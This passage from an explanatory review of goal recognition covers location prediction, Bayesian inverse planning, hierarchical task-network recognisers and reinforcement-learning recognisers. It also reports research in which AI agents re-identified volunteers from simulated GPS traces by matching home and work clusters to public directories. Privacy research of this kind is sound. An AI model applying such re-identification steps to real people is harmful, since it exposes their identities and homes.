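Recent studies use records from thousands of people instead of one. *TraveL* (2026) includes a test much like the commuter's, in which a model receives between half and seven-eighths of a path and predicts where it ends. The model outputs coordinates instead of choosing from a list, so it isn't limited to places the traveller already visits. On data from Porto, it was accurate enough to identify a district but not a building, with an average error of 0.67 kilometres compared with 0.75 for an earlier method.

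Other studies predict a person's next stop from earlier ones. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, by then an older language model, rank 100 possible next stops for residents of Shenzhen at two in the afternoon. Its first choice was correct 5.6 per cent of the time with no history from previous days, and 18.5 per cent with six days of history. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference overall. These scores aren't comparable with the commuter's 0.66, partly because the commuter study left out trips to new places, while only about 54 per cent of the true next stops in Shenzhen were places the person had visited earlier in the week.

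Accuracy also varies greatly with the data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) trained seven models to predict a person's location in the next half-hour slot. The best was right 93 per cent of the time on phone records from Shenzhen and 23 per cent on GPS records from Japan. The Shenzhen data had fewer than 1,000 possible locations, all cell towers, while the Japanese data had about 31,000 grid squares. Many of the correct predictions in Shenzhen were presumably that the person would stay where they were.

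Kouam and colleagues mainly studied what the models memorise. They compared the probability a model assigned to each training trajectory with those it assigned to similar trajectories not used in training. For a simple neural network trained on the Japanese data, 89 per cent of the training trajectories ranked in the top tenth of their comparison group. In the Shenzhen data, the network memorised people with regular, repetitive routines most strongly. Strongly memorised trajectories also tended to be easier to reconstruct for an attacker who knew the first hours and queried the model for the rest, though the effect varied in strength between datasets. The regularity that made the commuter predictable is therefore also a privacy risk when a company trains a model on such data and lets others query it.

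Removing names and disguising locations may not be enough to protect privacy. The publishers of the Japanese dataset had hidden the real coordinates and dates of 100,000 people's movements, but *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports recovering them. The researchers chose not to link the trajectories to individuals.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, did take that step, with 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They simulated three weeks of GPS readings around each volunteer's real home and workplace and gave them to AI agents that could search the web. The agents began much as the commuter program did, by finding the places where the readings clustered. They took the night-time cluster as the home and the weekday cluster as the workplace, then looked for a matching name in public directories and on company websites. They correctly named 18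 people and gave one wrong name. The researchers, searching manually, could identify only 25 of the 43 from public sources. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

In 2007, John Krumm tried something similar with a telephone directory and two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, and named about 5 per cent of the drivers. The two rates come from different countries and kinds of data, so not all of the difference is due to better software. Thees and colleagues note that real traces can be noisier than their simulated ones, which would make exact addresses harder to find. But real traces also show where people spend their free time, and an attacker could check those places against membership lists and event listings.

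## People judging where a moving figure is going

After watching a stranger take a few steps across an unfamiliar square, people can often guess where the stranger is going. They do this without the thirty days of GPS readings that the commuter program needed to learn one person's habits, or the knowledge of the rooms that the designers at Curtin used to write their policies. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested a possible explanation, which is that people expect an agent to reach its goal without wasting much effort. An observer can then work out how the agent would move towards each candidate goal and compare this with how it actually moves.

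Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning, because the observer reasons from actions back to a goal. The observer again uses Bayes' rule, but the likelihood comes from how efficiently different routes reach the goal instead of a designer's estimates or a log of past trips. People seem to expect efficient movement from a very early age. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others in which infants of six to twelve months expected even a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal.

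### Turning costs into probabilities

In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2, in proportion to the distance. Standing still also costs 1, which represents the agent's wish to make progress. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal.

An agent that always took the cheapest route would be too rigid a model, since a single odd step would rule out a goal completely. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that cheaper actions are only more probable, according to the softmax or Boltzmann formula:

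P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C(a)) / Σ_b exp(−β C(b))

Here C(a) is the cost of getting from state s to goal g if the agent takes action a first and then follows the lowest-cost route. The sum covers every action b available in s. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses low-cost actions. The agent picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always takes the lowest-cost action when β is high.

Suppose a person at tile 5 of the nine-tile corridor wants to reach the exit at tile 9. The trip takes 4 steps if the first step is east and 6 if it is west, because the person then has to undo that step.

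| β | Probability of a step east | Probability of a step west |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A β of 0.69 reproduces the probability of 0.8 used earlier for the corridor. At this value, each extra unit of cost halves an action's probability relative to the alternatives. Every wrong step in the corridor wastes two units, so the formula gives the same result there as a fixed probability of 0.8. It is more useful where several routes lead to the same place. A first step that makes the trip one unit longer is half as probable as the best one, and a first step that makes it six units longer is 1/64 as probable.

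### Explaining a detour

Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may just be moving erratically towards the place she always wanted to reach. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to her next goal. The researchers built a model for each of these explanations:

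- In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there. Any departure from the shortest path is noise.
- In the changing-goal model, the agent's goal can change after any action. A parameter γ sets how probable this is.
- In the subgoal model, the agent may visit another place on the way to its final goal. A parameter κ gives the prior probability that it has such a subgoal.

Suppose somebody leaves the office at tile 5, walks west to tile 2, then turns round and walks to the east exit. Under the fixed-goal model with β at 0.69, the three steps west are mistakes, each with probability 0.2. If the person meant to stop at a letterbox at tile 2, each of those steps had probability 0.8, which makes the path 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as probable.

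The letterbox is still the less likely explanation. If one walker in ten has a subgoal, and it is equally likely to be on any of the nine tiles, the prior odds of a subgoal at tile 2 against no subgoal are 1 to 81. The detour multiplies these odds by 64, which makes them 64 to 81. If the same person makes the same detour the next day, the odds are multiplied by 64 again and rise to about 51 to 1. An observer can explain any odd path by inventing enough subgoals, but the low prior on each one makes such explanations less probable.

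Under the changing-goal model, the person first headed for the west exit and then switched to the east exit. This may explain a single walk just as well, but an observer using this model would have no reason to expect another turn at tile 2 tomorrow.

### Three experiments in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared these models with people's judgements in three experiments. They also tested a simple rule that uses only the latest step and takes the agent's goal to be whatever it has just moved towards. This rule is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1.

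In the first experiment, 16 volunteers at MIT watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species that could not pass through walls. Letters marked three possible goals: A in the upper right corner, B in the lower right, and C in one of four other places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap. Each of the 99 clips paused partway along the path, and the volunteers chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

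The gap in the wall affected people's ratings even when the agent didn't use it. When the wall was solid and the agent went round the top, people rated A and B about equally likely. When there was a gap, they rated B lower, since an agent heading for B could have gone straight through. At one point in these clips, the latest step fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely because of the route so far. If the agent then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B.

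The latest-step rule could not reproduce the preference for A, because it had no record of the route. The fixed-goal model reproduced this preference but still favoured A after the turn. Only the changing-goal model closely matched both judgements.

In the second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw a whole path and then rated what the agent "had in mind" at an earlier point on it, for 95 combinations of path and point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models matched these ratings poorly, largely because each produced a single answer for the whole path, while people's answers changed along it.

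In the third experiment, which tested prediction, 23 volunteers watched an agent travel to a visible goal up to four times, from various starting points. They then rated two routes it might take from a new starting point, one direct and one through a place where the agent might have had a subgoal. People inferred a subgoal when the agent's paths bent for no visible reason, but not when it was only going around a wall. They were more confident when the detour was longer and when several trips passed through the same spot.

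The table gives the correlation between each model and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Current goal | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

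The latest-step rule does surprisingly well in the first column. Most steps in a maze point to the same goal whether or not the observer remembers the earlier ones, so the models' predictions differ on only a few clips. The evidence that people combine information from the whole path comes mainly from clips that the researchers designed to make those predictions differ. The 0.54 in the last column is for an extended version of the two models, which originally could not carry a goal over from one trip to the next.

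The fitted parameters are harder to interpret than the correlations. The changing-goal model fitted best with γ at 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Taken literally, the second value means people expected the agent to reconsider its goal at about two of every three steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the hindsight task may have encouraged people to see changes of goal. They had also told these volunteers that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

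People seem to have assumed changing goals in the first two experiments and subgoals in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains all the paths they have seen. In each experiment, the model that best fitted the ratings also gave the paths the highest probability. However, the researchers drew those paths, so the results show that people can use either explanation, but not how often they would use each on a real street.

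### Subgoals that make planning easier

The subgoal model treats a detour as evidence that the agent wanted to visit a particular place. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes another reason for passing through a place. For example, someone leaving work wants to post a letter but rarely walks from work to the post office. They may find it easier to head first for a familiar café roughly on the way and continue from there. They don't want coffee, but going to the café makes the route easier to work out.

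Their model chooses subgoals by adding the effort of planning to the effort of travel. Suppose the direct route takes 10 minutes to walk and planning it takes effort equivalent to 5 minutes, while the route by the café takes 12 minutes to walk and the equivalent of 1 minute to plan. The café route has the lower total, 13 minutes compared with 15. An observer who considers only distance would see a wasteful detour and might infer that the walker had a reason to visit the café.

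Correa and colleagues tested the model with 806 people and 30 networks of connected places. The subgoals people chose fit the model better than other theories of how an ideal planner would divide a task. They fit best with a simpler rule that favours places with high "betweenness centrality", meaning those on many of the shortest routes between other places. The central door C in the eight-room building is such a place. The result therefore gives some support to the wing policy "go to C" as a description of how people might plan, though the experiment did not involve walking through buildings.

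Observers cannot usually see how an agent has divided up its task. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to write their plans as programs. In the game Lightbot, participants programmed a robot to walk around a grid and switch on lights. They could put a sequence of instructions into a subroutine and call it repeatedly, much as an abstract policy can start the same lower policy many times.

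One task can be solved in 18 actions by moving the robot along an S-shaped path. A common program for this solution defines the subroutine "walk three times, then switch on the light" and calls it three times, which shortens the program to 13 instructions. Participants generally preferred solutions with fewer actions and shorter programs. They also reused subroutines more than a preference for short programs would predict.

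This preference could help an observer choose between hierarchies that produce the same movement, since one with a repeated part would be more probable. But the result may not apply directly to walking. The Lightbot players had to drag each instruction into place, so a subroutine saved them physical work. The game may also have prompted them to look for repetition that they would ignore when walking to a shop.

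People also look for this kind of structure in others' actions. According to *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018), people who watch an agent solve a problem interpret its actions as steps in a likely program.

### What a pause suggests

A list of positions leaves out how long the agent hesitated between them. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) tested whether people use this hesitation to infer goals. Fifty people watched short clips from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes a box through a maze. Each clip had one easy candidate goal and one hard one. The worker made the same three moves in both versions of a clip, but paused before the third for either half a second or three seconds. People were less likely to choose the easy goal after the long pause, although they still chose it more often than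 the hard one.

In a larger study, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) recruited 100 people and compared several cues. Before seeing any movement, people favoured goals that were easier to reach, but this preference mattered little once they saw an informative move. In puzzles where one goal was impossible, their average confidence in the possible goal was 0.56 beforehand. This rose to 0.81 if the worker moved towards the possible goal and fell to 0.24 if the worker moved towards the impossible one.

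People were willing to believe that an agent was attempting something it could not do. A planner that finds complete solutions has no route to an impossible goal, so it can't predict how an agent would pursue one. Zhang and colleagues found that people's judgements fitted much better with a planner that looks a limited distance ahead and keeps planning as it moves. The participants had solved similar puzzles themselves and usually took about 15 steps to realise that a goal was impossible, so they may have expected the agent to be equally short-sighted.

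### When the agent is not rational in the assumed way

The AHMM can describe any behaviour, efficient or not, but as Baker and colleagues point out, somebody has to supply the probability of each action for each goal. Inverse planning can predict behaviour in an unfamiliar building from the floor plan, the candidate goals, the costs and β. In the third maze experiment, people similarly predicted a route from a starting point they had never seen the agent use.

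But these predictions depend on the agent having the costs and knowledge that the observer assumes. In the maze models, every agent knows the whole layout. Suppose an agent wants B but takes the long way because it hasn't noticed the gap in the wall. If the long way adds 6 to the cost of reaching B and the gap adds 6 to the cost of reaching A, a softmax choice between the two routes with β = 0.69 makes the long way about 64 times as probable for an agent that wants A as for one that wants B. An observer who starts with equal priors therefore becomes almost certain that the agent wants A. If the observer allows a 30 per cent chance that the agent doesn't know about the gap, the odds in favour of A fall to about 3 to 1.

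Lowering β also makes the observer less confident, but it treats each odd choice as an independent mistake, and real mistakes often repeat. If a visitor turns the wrong way out of the same office every evening, the subgoal model will, after a few evenings, give a high probability to a letterbox that doesn't exist. The AHMM could represent the wrong turn as a habit with no purpose.

Researchers have since extended inverse planning to infer an agent's beliefs, preferences, costs and habits, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. This makes the assumption of rationality less restrictive but gives the observer more ways to explain the same detour.

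In 2023, Zhang and colleagues measured how a wrong model of thinking time affects goal recognition. They added simulated thinking times to ten standard sets of goal recognition problems, and their recogniser used the first quarter of each agent's actions to rank the candidate goals. On a scale where random guessing scores 10 and lower is better, it scored 6.06 from actions alone. Adding a model of thinking time that matched the simulated agent improved the score to 3.76, but adding a cruder model worsened it to 7.48.

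### Agreeing with people and being right

The correlations in the maze experiments measure how well a model matches people's judgements, not how often those judgements are correct. Baker and colleagues drew each path by choosing a goal for the agent and then whether it would go round the wall or through the gap. In one case, the agent's goal was B, but it took the long way round. People first thought it probably wanted A, then switched to B when it turned. The changing-goal model closely matched these judgements by inferring that the goal had changed, although it had not.

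People may also make poor use of thinking time, which does carry information about the goal. In the 2024 Sokoban study, people solving the puzzles thought for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. Observers' average confidence in the easy goal was 0.69 before they saw any movement, and 0.75 after they saw the worker make a move that followed a long pause. The move itself may have favoured the easy goal, so this increase is not clearly a mistake. But a recogniser that copied these judgements would copy any bias in them.

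To measure accuracy, researchers need agents whose goals they know. In a separate part of the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues gave 50 people Sokoban puzzles with assigned goals and recorded how long each person thought before the first move. That move was forced, so it gave no information about which of four possible goals the person had. A recogniser that used only actions ranked the true goal 2.5 on average, the same as guessing. Also using the length of the pause improved the average rank to 1.75.

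## Recognising goals with a planner and a task hierarchy

Baker and colleagues' model needs the cost of reaching each goal from every state the agent might be in. That is easy to calculate for a maze of 153 squares but not for a kitchen, where the state includes the contents of every pan. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and it computes only the plans requested. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed that a recogniser can use a planner in place of a ready-made set of plans or policies. The designer lists the candidate goals and describes what each action requires and changes, and the planner finds the plans.

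Their first recogniser kept a goal only if one of its optimal plans contained the observed actions in the order they were seen, with or without other actions between them. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the recogniser rules out C. It cannot rank I and K by probability.

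In a test on networks of connected places, with about 11 candidate destinations per problem, the recogniser narrowed the candidates to an average of 1.25 after observing 30 per cent of the agent's moves. But the agents always took an optimal route, and a single unnecessary step can make the recogniser rule out every candidate.

### Turning a cost difference into a likelihood

A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced this filter with probabilities. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in order and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

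P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

This is the softmax formula from the maze experiments, applied to two whole plans instead of to single steps.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of the bottom row of a grid five squares wide and four high. Each step up, down, left or right costs 1. The agent's goal is in the top row, either in the left corner (L), in the middle (M) or in the right corner (R), and the three goals have equal priors. The agent steps up. With β at 0.69, as before, the calculation is:

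| Goal | Cheapest plan with this step | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| M | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

An agent heading for M would have to take a longer route to avoid this step, while one heading for a corner could have started sideways without lengthening its route. The 2009 recogniser would keep all three goals, because each has a shortest route that starts with a step up.

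If the agent then steps left, the probability of L rises to 0.56 and the other two fall to 0.22 each. If it steps back to the right, it has wasted two steps whichever goal it wants. The 2009 recogniser would rule out all three goals, while the 2010 version would give each a probability of one third.

That last answer leaves out evidence from the first step, which favoured M. A softmax applied step by step would still favour M after the agent steps back. The planner's comparison does not capture this because the optimal plan for M that avoids the observed sequence also begins with a step up.

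Ramírez and Geffner point out another approximation in the formula, which uses only the best plan of each kind, regardless of how many there are. Ten shortest routes lead to L, and three of them begin with a step up and a step left. If the agent chose among the ten at random, the likelihood of those two steps would be 0.3, but the formula gives 0.5.

The method works with any standard planner. The recogniser adds a fact to the planning problem that becomes true only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order. The planner then finds one plan that reaches the goal with this fact true and another that reaches it with the fact false.

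Running the planner twice for every candidate goal can take a long time. In one set of problems, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the recogniser was given half of the agent's actions. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the recogniser took about 24 minutes per problem and always ranked the true word first or joint first. With a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds, it took 53 seconds but ranked the true word first or joint first in only 54 per cent of problems. When the fast planner kept improving its plans for four minutes, the recogniser did as well as it had with the slow one.

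### Tasks made of smaller tasks

These planners treat a plan as a flat list of actions. A hierarchical task network (HTN) also represents how larger tasks break down into smaller ones. A primitive task is an action the agent can perform directly, such as picking up an onion. A compound task, such as making soup, has to be broken down first. A method is one way to break down a compound task, and might replace "make soup" with "pick up the onion", "chop the onion" and "cook".

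A task network is a set of tasks with rules about their order. The rules can leave part of the order open. For example, the agent has to pick up the onion before chopping it, but it can fill the pot at any time before cooking. A solution breaks down every compound task into actions and puts all the actions in an order that obeys the rules and that the agent can carry out.

In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018), Höller, Behnke and colleagues give an example in which the task "move from A to C" has two methods. The first is to drive there on a direct road. The second is to move from A to some place B and then drive from B to C. The second method contains another "move" task, so the agent can apply it repeatedly to build a route of any length.

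Methods resemble the selections of an abstract policy, since both connect one layer to the next. But a method commits the agent to all of its subtasks, while an abstract policy selects one lower policy at a time and chooses again when that policy ends.

Höller and colleagues turned recognition into a single planning problem. They added a new task at the top of the hierarchy, with one method for each candidate goal, and changed the actions so that every solution had to contain the observed actions. An ordinary HTN planner then solves the problem, and the goal it chooses is the recogniser's answer.

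Each candidate goal either passes or fails this test, depending on whether the planner can fit the observations into a plan for it. The recogniser returns one goal that passes, usually one with a short plan, and doesn't indicate how it compares with the others. Höller and colleagues described producing probabilities as the natural next step.

The test also rules out a goal if the agent takes even one action that doesn't fit, because an HTN planner can't add an action that no method calls for. Suppose an agent making soup picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and goes back to cooking. If no method for making soup includes picking up a plate, the recogniser rejects soup as the goal, however well the other actions fit.

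### From a goal to what the observer sees

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) take that next step in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*. Their model describes in three stages how a goal leads to a series of observations.

Suppose an agent has two methods for making soup. It can open a tin and heat the soup, or it can use an onion. The onion method has four actions: pick up the onion, chop it, fill the pot and cook. The observer sees the agent do the first two.

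In the first stage, the agent chooses a method for each compound task, which produces a network N that contains only actions. The same softmax formula gives each method's probability from its cost, such as its number of subtasks. In their Kitchen experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same cost, so each soup method has probability 1/2. If there are several compound tasks, the model multiplies the probabilities of the chosen methods.

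In the second stage, the agent puts these actions in order. At each step t, it picks at random from the set A_t of actions that it could do next. The probability of a complete order π from the initial state s₀ is therefore

P(π | N, s₀) = Π 1/|A_t|

With the onion method, the agent first chooses between picking up the onion and filling the pot. If it picks up the onion, it then chooses between chopping it and filling the pot. After chopping it, the agent has only one available action at each step, so the order "pick up, chop, fill, cook" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

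The third stage covers how much of the plan the agent has carried out and how much of that the observer has seen:

P(O | π) = Σ_t P(t actions done | π) P(O | first t actions of π)

If the observer sees every action, only t = 2 fits the two observations. Zhang and colleagues assumed that every number of completed actions, including zero, is equally probable, so the probability that the agent has completed exactly two actions is 1/5 for a four-action plan and 1/10 for a nine-action plan. The model therefore favours the shorter of two plans that fit the observations equally well, as people also tend to. If the observer can miss actions, the model gives each action a fixed chance of being seen and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the observations could match the plan.

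Multiplying the three stages gives 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/40 for this way of making soup. An exact likelihood would add up this product for every way of making soup that fits the observations. It would then divide by the total probability of all the ways that work, because some random choices lead nowhere, such as choosing the onion method when there is no onion. Both sums are usually far too long to calculate. Zhang and colleagues keep only the largest term of each:

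P(O | goal) ≈ P(best plan that fits, and O) / P(best plan of any kind)

The best plan of any kind for soup is to use the tin, which has probability 1/2, so the approximation gives 1/40 ÷ 1/2 = 1/20, whereas the exact answer is 1/40.

The division also changes which goals look plausible. Suppose the lowest-cost plan for one goal costs 4 but doesn't fit the observations, and the lowest-cost plan that does fit costs 8. A second goal has only one plan, which fits and costs 10. Höller and colleagues' recogniser ranks the first goal higher because 8 is less than 10. The new model can rank the second goal higher, because an agent that wanted the first would probably have used the plan that costs 4.

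In practice, finding even these two best plans requires a further approximation, because an ordinary HTN planner looks for the lowest-cost plan, which isn't always the most probable. A short plan that depends on several choices among many methods can be less probable than a longer plan that involves no choices.

Running the planner twice for each of a thousand goals would also take too long, so the recogniser first makes a shortlist. It runs the planner on Höller and colleagues' combined problem, removes the goal in the answer, and repeats this until it has five goals or runs out of time. It then runs the planner once more for each shortlisted goal, without the observations. The posterior covers only the shortlist, so a true goal that isn't on it gets zero probability.

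### Allowing for an unrelated action

Zhang and colleagues handle the plate by letting the planner insert actions that no method calls for, which is known as task insertion. In the second stage, the inserted actions join the others, and the agent can pick them at any step where they are possible.

Suppose the agent picks up the plate straight after chopping the onion. With the plate always available as an extra option, the probability of this order is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18, compared with 1/4 before. The factor from the third stage also falls from 1/5 to 1/6, because the plan is now one action longer. Together these changes cut the likelihood of soup to a little under a fifth of its earlier value. The recogniser should therefore give soup a lower probability without ruling it out.

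The size of this reduction doesn't depend on how unusual the action is, because the model assigns a probability to when a cook would pick up a plate but not to whether the cook would pick one up at all. An action that is always available but that almost nobody performs while making soup would reduce the likelihood by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a goal keeps a positive probability whenever some plan for it contains the observations, provided the planner supports task insertion and always finds a solution if one exists. They had no such planner, so they couldn't run this part of their method. Without task insertion, the planner finds no plan for soup that includes the plate, so the likelihood can't be calculated.

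The paper instead shows how the older recogniser fails on one problem, in which the agent is making spaghetti carbonara. After a single action was inserted, adding milk to a second pan, the recogniser's output was that the agent was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the inserted action was adding spaghetti to a third pan, it found no solution. This confirms the older recogniser's weakness, but the evidence that the new one would do better is so far only mathematical.

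### Results in the kitchen and in Monroe

Zhang and colleagues tested the rest of the method on two sets of problems that Höller and colleagues used. The Kitchen problems involve 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which make more than 1,000 possible meals. Many meals begin with the same actions. Even after seeing a whole starter and main course, an observer can't tell whether the cook will make a dessert.

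The researchers compared three recognisers: Höller and colleagues' original, the three-stage model and a simplified version that uses only costs. The table shows how often each was right when it saw every action in the first part of the plan.

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höller and colleagues, single answer | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Three stages, first choice | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
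| Costs only, first choice | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| Three stages, true goal in top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Costs only, true goal in top three | 12.7% | 56.0% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| True goal on the shortlist of five | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gains in top-three accuracy, but this comparison gives the new recognisers three guesses and the old one a single guess. On first choices, the three-stage model is more accurate than the old recogniser early in the plan and less accurate from 60 per cent of the way through. With a random fifth of the actions hidden, their first choices were about equally accurate early on, but at the end the three-stage model was right 66 per cent of the time and the old recogniser 86 per cent.

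The ranked list is still useful, for example to a kitchen assistant that could prepare for three possible meals. The three-stage model's list is the better one in the first half of the plan, where its main limit is the shortlist. After 20 per cent of the plan, the true meal is missing from the shortlist in more than three quarters of cases, and calculating probabilities cannot restore it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's weaker results late in the plan to the use of cost-minimising planners to generate the test plans, which favours the two recognisers that rely on cost. This is plausible, although Höller and colleagues note that the planner they used to create the original Kitchen plans doesn't always find the lowest-cost plan.

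For each goal, the costs-only version uses the difference in cost between the optimal plan that fits the observations and the optimal plan overall. On the grid, this difference is zero for L, M and R after the first step up, so the step provides no evidence for M. Ramírez and Geffner used a similar example to explain why they compared plans that include the observations with plans that avoid them. Such ties may explain why the costs-only version's first choices scored almost exactly the same as the old recogniser's when every action was visible.

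The second set of problems, Monroe, covers responses to emergencies such as blocked roads and power cuts. It has ten types of goal, and an average plan has 9.6 actions. After 10 per cent of the plan, the three-stage model had the true goal in its top three 65 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the old recogniser. After 20 per cent of the plan, the figures were 90 per cent and 65 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent after 30 per cent of the plan.

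The perfect score depends partly on the choice of problems, because the researchers left out those on which the old recogniser needed more than 500 seconds. On their own selection of Monroe problems, Höller and colleagues found that their recogniser still made mistakes after seeing nearly the whole plan. One type of goal was to provide heating for a particular person, but its actions only supplied electricity and turned on the heating at that person's location. If two people were there, nothing in the plan showed which of them the agent meant to help.

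The extra planning makes the new method slower. In the Kitchen tests, it took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem on a laptop, compared with 5.1 seconds for the old method. The system at Curtin had to process a new position about twice a second.

### Task networks and the AHMM

Task networks suit plans in which the agent must complete certain steps but can choose their order. If somebody has ten errands to do in any order before going home, a task network can represent them as ten tasks, each with a rule that it must come before "go home". An AHMM policy chooses its next step from the current state, so the state or the policy's memory must record which errands are finished, and ten errands have 1,024 possible combinations of finished and unfinished. For one Kitchen meal, Höller and colleagues counted more than 2 × 10³⁷ possible orders.

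A task network can also represent an agent that mixes the steps of two goals, such as making pasta and making a sauce. The basic AHMM has only one top-level policy at a time, and Bui and colleagues left switching between top-level policies for future work.

A planner can also find a new route when a cupboard blocks a door, once the designer has updated the description of the building. But the designer still has to write the task hierarchy, and the recogniser can't interpret a way of making soup that no method covers unless it can insert the missing actions.

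The AHMM is better suited to uncertain movement and poor sensors. The planners here assume that every action has a known result and that the observer knows the initial state. The three-stage model allows the observer to miss an action but not to mistake one action for another. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledged in 2010 that recognisers with fixed policies can handle uncertain actions and sensors that their own method can't, but they doubted that those recognisers would work well over long plans.

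The Kitchen and Monroe benchmarks contain symbolic actions, such as "add milk to pan 2", and no tracked movement. To use the three-stage model at Curtin, another program would first have to convert noisy positions into a list of actions, and the recogniser would treat any mistake in the list as something the person had done. One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests came closer to tracking, since the recogniser inferred a student's activity from changes of location on a campus. But it received each change as a correct symbol and had only two goals to choose between.

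## Comparing a path with policies learned for each goal

A planner needs someone to describe what every action requires and changes. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusts its policy towards the actions that earn more reward. A program rewarded for reaching the east exit learns a policy for going there.

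The recogniser trains one policy for each candidate goal before it observes the agent. Given part of a path, it compares the agent's actions with those each policy would have chosen and picks the goal whose policy matches best. Nearly all the computation happens during training, so the comparison can take a fraction of a second.

One simple score is the average squared error, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

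S_g = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here T is the number of observed steps, aₜ is the action the agent took in state sₜ, and π_g(sₜ) is the action the policy for goal g predicts in that state. In the corridor, a step east can count as +1 and a step west as −1. Suppose the car-park policy always predicts +1 and the street policy always predicts −1. A person leaves the office at tile 5 and takes four steps.

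| Step | Action | Squared error, car park | Squared error, street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 → 7 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 → 6 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 → 7 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **−1** | **−3** |

The car park ranks first, as it would under Bayes' rule. With equal priors and the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these four steps give odds of 16 to 1 for the car park. If the corridor were longer and the person repeated the same pattern, the odds would rise to 256 to 1, but the two scores would stay at −1 and −3. An average is enough to rank the goals, but it doesn't show how much evidence there is.

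### DRACO: practising in a simulator

Amado and colleagues' program, GRAQL, keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. This works on a small grid but not for a robot arm, which can be in infinitely many positions. In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Ben Nageris, Felipe Meneguzzi and Reuth Mirsky replace the table with neural networks, which can generalise from one position to similar ones. Their recogniser, DRACO, trains two networks per goal. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The closer an action brings the agent to the goal, the higher its reward.

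DRACO compares an action with a policy in two main ways. The first measures the distance between the observed action and one drawn from the policy. The second, the Z-score, divides the observed action's difference from the policy's average action by the policy's standard deviation, so the same difference gives a lower score when the policy's actions vary more. For example, if an arm moves 2 millimetres further left than the policy's average, the Z-score is 2 when the standard deviation is 1 millimetre and 0.5 when it is 4 millimetres.

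DRACO averages these distances over the path and gives goals with smaller averages higher probabilities. For the four steps in the corridor, the first measure gives average distances of 0.5 and 1.5. If each goal's probability is proportional to exp(−distance), the car park gets 0.73, compared with 0.94 from Bayes' rule. Repeating the pattern would leave the car park's probability at 0.73 because the averages would stay the same.

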